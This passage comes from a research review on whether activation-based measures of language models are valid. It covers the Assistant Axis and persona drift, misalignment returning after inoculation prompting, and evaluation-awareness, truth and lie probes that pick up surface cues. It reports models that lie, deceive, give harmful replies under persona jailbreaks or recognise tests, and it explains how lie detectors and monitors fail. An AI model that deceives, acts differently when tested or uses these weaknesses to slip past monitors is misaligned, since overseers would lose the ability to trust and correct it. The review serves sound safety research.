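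A falling projection does not by itself mean that the model behaves worse, so a separate experiment tested whether the two are related. It combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to get 2,750 opening exchanges, and recorded the projection of each opening reply. It then continued every exchange with each of 440 harmful requests, such as one for help with a ransomware attack, and a judge model counted the harmful replies. Lower projections in the opening reply went with higher rates of harmful replies in the next turn, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude.

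The score in this test is taken before the behaviour, and on a different question. The correlation is moderate, though, and its square corresponds to 15% to 27% of the variation in harm rates. Replies near the Assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harm, while replies far from it led to harm in some roles and not in others. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default persona, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the default persona makes harmful traits possible but does not determine them. The data fit this conclusion better than the broader claim that the axis measures harmfulness.

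The role prompt is an obvious common cause here because it is still in place when the harmful request arrives. A prompt to play a demon could lower the projection and separately make harmful answers more likely. Since each role has ten opening exchanges, a stricter test could check whether, within a role, the openings with the lowest projections are followed by the most harm.

In a second analysis, the team used a separate small model to convert 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning. From the embedding of a message alone, a regression predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection of the reply that followed, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. The model's position on the axis thus depends mostly on what the user has just written. Much of the fall in the therapy conversations may reflect messages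 that become more emotional, rather than a state that builds up over the conversation, which is what "drift" suggests.

One case study comes closer to a comparison within a prompt. A user told Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who deals in inside knowledge, and the projection dropped. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to the normal range, although the original instruction was still in the conversation. The model had consistently given unethical information before this, but it now refused a request about fake passports in half of the samples. This is expected if the projection tracks whether the model has left its default persona. But the requests for explanations also changed the text, which may have restored the refusals in some other way.

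The team used steering to test whether movement along the axis changes behaviour. When they steered away from the Assistant, models more often claimed to be the person in their role prompt, with an invented name or birthplace, and strong steering often produced mystical prose. They also tested 1,100 prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful material. Without steering, these succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced the rate, usually because the model redirected its answer to something harmless and sometimes because it refused.

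The team also developed a gentler intervention, activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h → h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 3. An activation with a projection of 5 does not change, because the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0. For an activation with a projection of 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 3. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of projections in a large collection of default and role-played replies, which is close to the default persona's average. They applied the cap to 8 of 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

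Capping cut harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The team chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these kinds of tests, so the best setting would probably do somewhat worse on new prompts. They also replayed conversations in which the uncapped models had encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts. With the cap, the models gave more measured answers and suggested contact with other people.

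The reduction is large enough to matter for safety, whatever the axis measures. But like other steering results, it doesn't show what a low projection means in an ordinary conversation.

### Predicting when a trained-in behaviour returns

A measure can also compare the model's current state with its state during training, which requires no direction for the trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to study behaviour that training left in a model but mostly hid. Models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, sometimes also become harmful on unrelated subjects. Inoculation prompting reduces this by adding an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and leaving it out after training. The behaviour can return when a later prompt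 resembles the training context.

The team trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five harmful datasets, each with this instruction. They then tried 18 system prompts, including the original instruction, "You write secure code" and a request to be practical and decisive, and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers under each. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the average rate was 1.2% with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the original instruction.

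The predictor was the cosine similarity between the activation at the last prompt token and the average activation over the inoculated training examples. The team computed it on one set of questions and measured behaviour on another, so no question could raise both measures. They then calculated the rank correlation between similarity and misalignment across the system prompts. In a second experiment, they used 20 system prompts, with writing in capital letters as the hidden behaviour.

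| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text-embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text baseline uses a separate embedding model to compare the wording of each system prompt with that of the training instruction. Hidden-state similarity did better in all four cases. The choice of layer may explain part of this advantage, because the team used the layer with the highest correlation in a sweep. However, they describe the prompts in that sweep as held out.

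Using separate question sets does not remove the system prompt as a common cause, because both measurements use the same 18 or 20 prompts. Many of the prompts in the misalignment experiment also fall into two obvious groups, those that ask for bad behaviour ("You give bad advice", "You are a bad advisor") and those that do not ("You give good advice", the lawyer and accountant prompts). A correlation across all 18 could come largely from the difference between these groups, as in the invented example. A correlation within the harmless-looking prompts would be more informative, because a safety team might overlook those prompts.

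The text baseline is also weaker than it looks. In the capitals experiment, the prompts included "Do not write in uppercase" and "Use normal sentence case". Embeddings tend to place sentences about the same subject close together even when their meanings are opposite, which probably explains the negative correlations. A person would see that these prompts discourage capitals. The result shows that hidden states predict the behaviour better than similarity of wording does, but not that they predict it better than a competent reader would. Prompts such as "Write like a royal herald" would make a fairer test. Kwon and colleagues note that the evidence is correlational and does not show that the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

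### New data and added value

The prompts in these studies resemble the material the researchers used to build the measures. A stricter test applies a measure to data that other people collected for other purposes. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built directions for deception and sycophancy from invented characters, such as a spin doctor and a whistleblower. They then applied the directions to ten other datasets without training on any of them, and the directions separated the two classes to a useful degree.

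They then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Probes that received only an activation's projections onto the three main persona directions usually transferred better than probes that received the whole activation, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. One would expect this if the full activation let probes pick up cues specific to one dataset. For sycophancy, the five datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between them. The label "sycophancy" may therefore cover two kinds of behaviour that need separate measures. The main results come from a model with only 3 billion parameters, with a replication on one of 8 billion.

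Even a measure that works on new data may tell a researcher nothing that the text does not. Psychologists test for this with incremental validity, the improvement in prediction when a new measure joins the ones already available:

ΔR² = R²(existing predictors + new measure) − R²(existing predictors)

R² is the share of variance in the outcome that a set of predictors explains. If a reader's rating of the prompt explains 50% of the variance in harmful replies, and the rating and an internal score together explain 53%, the score adds only 3 percentage points, even if the score alone has a correlation of 0.70 with harm.

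Schiekiera and colleagues ran this kind of test in reverse, asking how much a model's word choices reveal about its hidden states that other sources do not. They collected word choices with two tasks. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 other nouns and picked the two most closely related to it, with enough rounds to compare every noun with every other. In the free-association task, it listed any five words associated with a noun, 126 times for each noun. Each task yielded about 600 usable associations per noun.

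Averaged over eight models and all layers, word similarities derived from forced choice correlated at 0.43 with the similarities between hidden states, while those from free association correlated at 0.18. The hidden states were the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the behavioural measure. Forced-choice answers concentrate on a fixed set of words, whereas free answers scatter over a large vocabulary and leave few overlaps to compare. A weak correlation between an internal measure and a behaviour may therefore reflect poor measurement of the behaviour. The forced-choice correlation also varied with the context in which the team recorded the hidden states. It was 0.46 when the word appeared in the task instructions and 0.35 when they averaged the word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences.

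The hidden states of the other seven models gave a much higher correlation than either task, at 0.74. Most of what behaviour reveals about a model's word similarities could therefore be knowledge about English that all these models share. To isolate what was specific to each model, the team fitted a regression on 80% of the words and tested it on the remaining 20%, forming pairs only within each group so that no word appeared in both. Two older language models and the consensus of the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance in hidden-state similarity. Adding the model's own behaviour raised this to 58.7%.

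The gain is small but positive on words that were not used to fit the regression. The correlation of 0.43 alone would have suggested a much closer connection between a particular model's behaviour and its internal state. Measures such as the Assistant Axis need a similar comparison. One would predict harmful replies from an embedding of the conversation or a judge's reading of it, then add the projection and measure how much the prediction improves on new conversations. Since a single user message predicts more than half the variance in the projection, the improvement could be much smaller than the correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 suggests.

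### When the criterion is weak

All these tests assume that the researchers have measured the behaviour properly. Some behaviours are easy to count. In the capitals experiment, Kwon and colleagues counted a reply if at least 80% of its words were in uppercase. There is no such rule for evil, sycophancy or persona drift, so researchers usually ask another language model to grade the replies. Lu and colleagues compared their judge of harmful replies with a human on 200 cases and found 91.6% agreement. This is reassuring for harm, which people can often recognise in a reply, but we can infer little from it about how well a judge would recognise a personality.

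Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, combine a judge with activations in one personality score, which they call Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation, or PVNI. They prompt a model to show a trait such as extraversion, then to avoid it, and have a judge grade both sets of answers from 0 to 100. They also record its activations under a neutral prompt. With average activations μ₊, μ₋ and μ₀ for the three prompts and average grades g₊ and g₋ for the first two, the score is

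c = (μ₀ − μ₋) · (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖²

score = g₋ + c (g₊ − g₋)

The number c measures how far along the line from "avoid" to "show" the neutral activations lie, and the method limits it to between 0 and 1. If the "avoid" grade is 20, the "show" grade is 90 and c is 0.4, the model scores 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 48 for extraversion.

The judge never grades the neutral answers. The score in effect predicts how extraverted the judge would rate them, and it is accurate only if grades rise in proportion to the projection. The grades that Ma and colleagues report for answers to open-ended questions allow a rough check. For Llama-3-8B, the activation score and the open-ended grade are close on agreeableness (96 and 95) but differ on conscientiousness (87 and 98) and neuroticism (32 and 12). Both methods use the same judge model, so even close agreement would be limited evidence of validity. Ma and colleagues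 present the method mainly as a way to reduce variation between prompt wordings, and acknowledge that the absolute values can reflect the judge's preferences. A score that is stable across wordings could therefore still measure something other than the intended trait.

A judge may also grade style instead of the trait. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured persona drift from behaviour alone in 57 real sessions of people working with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied a session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language. A judge model then rated the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift score is the rating after meaningless text of the same length minus the rating after the real session. In one long session, 17 of 23 models had drifted by at least 0.3 points.

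To check the judge, the team counted six features of each answer: hedging phrases, expressive phrases, commitment to a named favourite, dashes, paragraph breaks and length. The main pattern of variation in these features accounted for 35% of their variance and correlated with the judge's ratings. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that the drift is real and not produced by the judge. The correlation does show that the answers changed, but it would also appear if the judge gave lower ratings to answers that were long, chatty or full of dashes. An internal measure that responded to such features would then correlate with the drift score without measuring anything about the model's persona.

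In control tests, scores for factual questions, such as the capital of France, did not drift in 21 of 22 models, so a long session does not lower the score for every answer. Sessions from unrelated projects lowered the ratings about as much as the model's own session did. The effect therefore seems to come from real working text in general, not from particular events in one session.

The drift score also depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, five families of judges gave the same model average drifts from −0.12 to +0.17, so they disagreed about whether it had drifted at all, though they agreed that certain other models drifted more. The scale can also hide drift. Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost none in the long session, but its answers scored only 0.88 out of 3 even after filler text, so they had little room to fall.

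The attempted remedy also casts doubt on the criterion. When the team inserted a short reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, one model's ratings rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Since the rubric gives higher ratings to answers that disclaim preferences, the reminder almost supplies the right answer. However, a similarly structured exchange about converting units, with no mention of personas, also raised ratings to 2.00. Ding and colleagues say that they measure the register of a model's answers, meaning their tone and manner, and do not assume an underlying persona that changes. Under that interpretation, dashes and length could be part of what they set out to measure, but they contaminate the score when someone uses it to validate an internal measure of persona.

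The team compared their ratings with the Assistant Axis in one model, Qwen 3 32B. After a long session, the model's projection on the axis had moved away from the Assistant end, and they steered it back in steps at the middle layer. The projection recovered, but the ratings fell slightly. Four steering strengths in one model are too few to establish that the two move in opposite directions. Lu and colleagues had also steered this model at a middle layer and changed whether it claimed to be human, so the axis does affect some persona-related behaviour. The correlation alone is not enough to tell whether the axis and the ratings capture different parts of what people call a persona, or whether at least one of them is a poor measure of it.

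## Controls for the surface form of prompts

Test prompts and user prompts differ in many ways besides purpose. Test questions often have lettered options, run to a similar length, use textbook vocabulary and come from a handful of published datasets. A score that responds to any one of these features can separate the two groups well.

Suppose 90 of 100 test prompts contain lettered options, but only 10 of 100 user prompts do. If prompts with options score 1 and the rest score 0, the test prompt scores higher in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs of one test prompt and one user prompt, and the two tie in 18%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.90. Among prompts with options, however, every score is the same, so the AUROC is 0.50.

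A difference of means picks up such features automatically. Write an activation as a sum of effects:

h = C u_C + F u_F + rest

Here C is the strength of the construct, F is a surface property, and the vectors u_C and u_F are the ways in which each one moves the activation. If the rest averages out, subtracting the two group averages gives

d = ΔC u_C + ΔF u_F

where ΔC and ΔF are the average differences between the groups. If one group has more lettered options, the direction points partly towards lettered options. A trained probe may rely on the options entirely.

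A prompt's wording can distort both the direction and the behavioural criterion used to test it. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, gave a small model coding tasks that have no honest solution, then sent follow-up messages in eight tones. The "pressure" message said that only the visible tests mattered and that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. The "calm" message asked for a truthful answer. Phrases counted as signs of a shortcut, such as "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", appeared in 11 of 20 replies to the pressure message and in none of 20 replies to the calm one. However, the pressure message itself contained these phrases. The direction from calm to pressure may therefore equally represent pressure, permission to cheat, or the repeated phrases. An urgent message without explicit permission produced the phrases in only 3 of 20 replies, and Usman concludes that permission mattered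 more than stress.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with many weights can learn almost any labelling, whatever the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech labels at random and kept it for all occurrences. If "dog" drew the label for past-tense verbs, it had that label in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

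selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because the second probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy hardly changed.

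Ranking ELMo's two layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would let the probe use it as a shortcut to part of speech.

Other researchers have questioned control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best way to solve one is pure memorisation, whereas in real language a word's part of speech can depend on context. The word "love", for example, can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on a control task. It ranked worst in the study by selectivity, but the study's other tests suggested otherwise.

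Random labels have a bigger limitation for measures such as evaluation awareness, because they break the label's link with layout as well as its link with the construct. In the invented example, the rule "options mean test" is right for 90% of prompts with the real labels and about 50% with random ones, so its selectivity is 40 points even though it detects only layout. When another property is correlated with the label, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

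A better control shuffles the labels but keeps their link with the suspected surface property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead to success. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes exceed the control by an average AUROC of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they detect more than position.

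The same shuffle would detect the layout rule. If labels move only among prompts with the same layout, 90 of the 100 prompts with options still have the label "test". The rule is still right 90% of the time, and its selectivity falls from 40 points to zero.

### Simple baselines for evaluation awareness

Nguyen and colleagues derived their main direction by contrasting yes and no answers to 203 questions about whether the model is aware of being tested. They balanced the options A and B across the set so that the direction would not simply represent a letter. Layout, length and topic are the same on both sides of the contrast.

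The team then tested the direction on prompts that could differ in form as well as purpose, where it reached an AUROC of 0.816. To see whether form explained this result, they classified the same prompts by length alone, which gave 0.584, and by number of special characters, which gave 0.598. They concluded that the direction had picked up meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than spurious correlations.

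The baselines make prompt length alone and special characters alone unlikely explanations. They do not account for vocabulary, lettered options or the source of the prompts, and a classifier that could use every word would be much harder to beat.

The comparison with random directions is also weaker than it looks. Reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2, and a random draw is about as likely to produce a direction as its reverse. The average AUROC over random directions is therefore close to 0.5 even when many of them separate the groups well, so the spread of their AUROCs is more informative.

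The team's conclusion is harder to reconcile with their result for a second direction, which they built from 612 questions about whether simple factual statements are true. At its best layer, this direction separated the testing and deployment prompts with an AUROC of 0.795, nearly as high as that of the direction built from questions about being tested. Both directions come from contrasting answers to closed questions, and they may share something that comes from that format. If a direction built from questions about general facts does this well, a high AUROC on these prompts is poor evidence of evaluation awareness.

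### Crossing layout with purpose

In ordinary data, benchmark layout and evaluation go together. To find out which one a probe follows, a researcher needs prompts in which they come apart. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, assembled four groups of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

- **Evaluation in benchmark layout:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three public tests of knowledge, science and mathematics.
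- **Deployment in conversational layout:** users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations.
- **Deployment in benchmark layout:** messages from ShareGPT that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
- **Evaluation in conversational layout:** the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations.

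The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the user messages. Devbunova therefore sampled user messages until their lengths matched those of the questions, with 1,076 prompts in each group.

The standard probe, a logistic regression on the activation at the last token, was trained to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user messages. A second probe was trained on all four groups, so that layout no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

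| Prompts | Purpose and layout | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation, benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Evaluation, conversational | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User messages | Deployment, conversational | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user messages | Deployment, benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The crossed design allows separate estimates of the effects of layout and purpose. The standard probe averages 96.7% over the two groups in benchmark layout and 0% over the two conversational groups. It averages 49.4% over the two evaluation groups and 47.3% over the two deployment groups. The difference is therefore about 97 percentage points for layout and about 2 for purpose.

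Formal language did not have the same effect as layout. When DeepSeek rewrote the user messages in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe classed about 0% as evaluation. Devbunova also found that some benchmark-style rewrites contained answers by accident. Cleaning these up raised the share of multiple-choice rewrites that the probe classed as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%, so the stray answers had been hiding part of the layout effect.

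The standard probe clearly follows layout, but the two striking figures need careful interpretation. The 0% on MuTual may be correct, because the first line of a dialogue, without its test question, gives a model little reason to suspect a test. When a user's request rewritten as an exam item scores as a test, the probe may be accurately detecting that the model has mistaken the request for one. Devbunova claims only that the usual training data do not isolate evaluation awareness, not that the model lacks it.

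### Testing the repaired probe

Training on all four groups cut the error on rewritten user messages from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova takes this as a sign that the probe has learned the underlying concept. But the source of a prompt still predicts its label perfectly, because every evaluation prompt comes from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT. The test set was a random fifth of the same pooled data, so every source in it also appeared in training.

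The probe could get these results by learning each source's style. MuTual lines are short pieces of dialogue, and DeepSeek's rewrites probably share phrasing that human-written benchmark questions lack. Length may also help the probe distinguish the sources, because only the benchmark questions and the ordinary user messages were matched for length, while the MuTual lines are shorter and the rewrites slightly longer.

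The probe classed 100% of the MuTual prompts as evaluation, which adds to this suspicion. These prompts are opening lines of everyday conversations. If they contain hardly any sign of a test, the probe has more likely learned to recognise the dataset than to detect evaluation.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections for testing whether models comply with harmful requests. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. This may not be an error, because a model may take a plainly worded harmful request for a real one. But this was the only test of the repaired probe on prompts from new sources, and it doesn't support the idea that the probe detects evaluation in general.

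A stricter experiment would hold out whole sources from training, for example by testing the probe on a new benchmark and a different log of user messages. DeepSeek could also rewrite the benchmark questions, so that both sets of prompts carry traces of the same rewriter. Including opening lines from dialogues that nobody wrote for a test would also help. If the probe classified those lines as evaluation too, it would be detecting the style of MuTual.

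### Matched pairs

A researcher can write pairs of texts that differ only in the words that matter, instead of breaking the link between layout and label across a large dataset. Heidari and colleagues did this with their sixteen pairs, which match in style, length and topic. They tested the resulting direction on 100 user prompts from WildChat and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they do not believe.

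In all six models, the direction separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. Random directions had AUROCs close to 0.5 with little spread, so an arbitrary direction would not have done as well.

Matching sets ΔF to zero for the matched properties, which keeps them out of the direction. It does not keep them out of the score. If the direction is proportional to u_C, the score of a new text is proportional to

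u_C · h = C (u_C · u_C) + F (u_C · u_F) + rest

The second term disappears only if u_C and u_F are perpendicular. If u_C is (1, 0) and u_F is (0.6, 0.8), for example, a text with the surface property but not the construct scores 0.6, compared with 1 for a text with the construct alone.

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark and WildChat prompts in their test set differ in topic, style and length, but argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate a direction built from matched pairs. That is plausible for the direction, but the AUROC on unmatched prompts could still reflect those surface differences rather than the construct.

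One result suggests that content affects the score. In Nemotron, averaging activations over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the MASK prompts tended to score as more deployment-like than the real user prompts. This reversed the pattern for the GSM8K and TruthfulQA benchmarks, whose prompts tended to score as more test-like. Such a reversal could occur if the score responds to what the prompts are about, but should not if it measures test recognition.

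The team also compared the direction with the models' written replies, sampling three for each of 1,000 MASK prompts. A judge model graded each reply from 0 (no sign that the model thinks it is being tested) to 3 (the model changes its answer for that reason). In every model, at least 93.9% of replies got a 0. The correlation between projection and grade stayed below 0.19 in magnitude at every layer, and in four of the six models the highest correlation was lower than that for random directions. This is only weak evidence against the direction, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nearly all the grades were 0, which leaves little variation to predict.

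Steering had a clearer effect. Pushing activations towards the evaluator side raised the average grade by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many settings produced empty replies. The direction can therefore make some models write about being evaluated. This is less surprising because the pairs that define the direction explicitly mention an AI evaluator.

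### Truth and deception probes

Earlier probes for truth had the same problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of LLaMA 30b to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on other subjects correctly classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts. Accuracy at the same layer fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

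A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a negated statement the same way as the original and be right about 17% of the time. The probes' actual accuracy was between that and chance. They may have responded largely to whether the words in a statement belong together, which matches truth only when every statement is affirmative.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts to the training data, together with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer. They concluded that the original probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

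Later truth probes work better on negated statements, especially in more capable models. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that classifiers that use a model's activations to distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes do not transfer to other tasks. A probe can work on negated statements and still measure something narrower than truth.

Detecting a lie also requires knowing that the model believes the opposite of what it says. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on two kinds of lying. In the first, a prompt gave the model a reason to lie. The second used 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say otherwise, and Cooney verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Across 31 models, all four detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. On the trained models, both activation probes and a detector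 based on the model's output probabilities performed much worse.

The probes may partly have been detecting the prompt's encouragement to lie, which is absent when the lie comes from training. The drop does not prove this, because training may also have changed how the models represent lying. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.82. Cooney warns that this score is partly an artefact, because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in the reasoning.

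The way lies are labelled can let a detector score well without detecting lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Every lie therefore comes with an instruction to deceive, and a detector could learn to recognise that instruction instead. The study is designed to check for this kind of problem by scoring each detector on types of lie absent from its training data.

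*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) ran such a check on language models fine-tuned to say whether they had lied, rather than on probes. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On new types it was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another, playing chess badly on purpose, but detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play. The team found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did. However, their labels were noisy, and about a quarter changed when a stronger model reviewed them.

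Even a perfect probe for falsehood would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. In Messick's terms, a truth probe used as a deception probe underrepresents its construct, and its scores can also contain irrelevant variance from the form of its training statements. Removing layout cues would address the irrelevant variance, but the probe would still miss deception that involves no false statements.

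Probes for harmful requests show a similar weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues observed that these probes do poorly on unfamiliar inputs, and found in controlled experiments that the probes had learned superficial patterns rather than harmfulness.

### What each control rules out

The controls exclude different explanations, and passing one gives no assurance about the others.

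| Control | Explanation it weakens if the measure passes | What can still produce the score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe memorised its training examples | Any cue that travels with the real labels |
| Text-only classifier that does worse than the probe | The cues that the classifier can read account for the result | Features of the text that the classifier misses |
| Matched pairs | The direction contains the matched properties | Unmatched wording, and surface differences in the texts it later scores |
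| Crossed factors | The score follows the crossed property | Source, or anything else that still goes with the label |
| Transfer to a new format | The score depends on features of the old format | Cues that both formats share |

When a text-only classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence of anything beyond what can be inferred from the text. The probe may still detect more than surface form. The model computes its activations from the text, so a good enough classifier could predict even a perfectly valid score from the text alone.

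Researchers also cannot rule out every surface explanation by adding controls. Crossing ten yes-or-no properties produces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, or about one prompt per combination in a group the size of Devbunova's. However many properties they control for, someone who searches a finite collection of prompts long enough will find another property that happens to match the labels, such as a rare word or a punctuation pattern.

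Controlling for every surface property of the prompts would leave no difference in internal state to measure. A model receives only tokens, so two prompts that match in every surface property are the same prompt and produce the same activations. If a model recognises one prompt as a test and another as a real request, it must be responding to some difference in their text.

A more realistic control gives the model different reasons to suspect a test, such as a mention of grading in one prompt and an implausible set of files in a coding task in another. The score should be high for both prompts and low for ordinary requests for help writing exam questions, which only look like tests.

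## Repeating the measurement with different prompt wordings

A measurement must be reliable to be valid, meaning that it must give similar results when repeated. If two models swap places in a ranking whenever the prompts are rephrased, researchers can learn little about the models from the ranking. Reliability is not sufficient, since a score that tracked only prompt length would repeat perfectly. Researchers often check an internal measure on new test prompts, but they seldom recompute its direction from contrasting prompts that are worded differently.

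### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach, co-author of the 1955 paper on construct validity, and three colleagues set out a general method for such problems, called generalizability theory, in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). A pupil's essay grade, for example, depends on the pupil, the topic and the grader. The pupil is the object of measurement. The topic and grader are facets, meaning conditions that the examiners could have chosen differently. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) splits the variance of such grades into seven parts: one each for persons, tasks and raters, one for each pair of these, and one for all three, which also contains the leftover noise.

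For an internal measure that compares models, the object is the model, and the facets include the test prompts and the wrapper, the wording placed around a fixed task to create the contrast. An invented example with two models shows why the parts matter:

| | Wrapper 1 | Wrapper 2 | Wrapper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Between wrappers 1 and 2, both scores rise by 0.10 and model B stays ahead. This main effect of the wrapper makes scores from different studies incomparable but doesn't change the ranking. Model A leads under wrapper 3, so wrapper and model interact. If a study had used only wrappers 1 and 3, both models would average 0.275, and differences between the models would explain none of the variance.

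Which parts of the variation count as error depends on the research question. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats the choice of language model as a facet, a possible source of error, because it measures something other than the models. Differences between wrappers count as error only if all the wrappers are meant to measure the same construct. For this reason, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the scoring the same.

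### Two studies of evaluation awareness and model size

Whether larger models are more aware of being tested matters for safety, because it would make tests of future models less trustworthy. Two studies reached different answers with nearly the same instrument. Both built their direction from the contrast questions of Nguyen and colleagues, and both scored it on the same 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. Their results come down to one number per model:

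score = the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

The vertical bars remove the sign, so a direction that ranks the prompts backwards counts as much as one that ranks them correctly.

Chaudhary and colleagues reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that this score rises with model size as a power law across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They left Qwen models out of the main analysis because these did not follow the trend, and cited reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark material. They also tested one 20-billion-parameter model with three chat templates (the markup that separates the user's text from the model's). The developer's default template gave a much higher score than the other two. Chaudhary and colleagues inferred that the other templates reduce the model's apparent awareness, but the result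 also shows that the score depends on the template as well as the model.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek tested 11 models from three families and found no such law. The families included Qwen, which the other study had left out of its main analysis. In six Qwen 2.5 models, the best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and partly recovered at larger sizes. In three Gemma 2 models, it fell steadily from 0.756 to 0.586 as model size increased. The highest AUROC, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Manek also asked that model directly whether each prompt was a test. Of its answers, 60% were usable, and 50.8% of those were correct.

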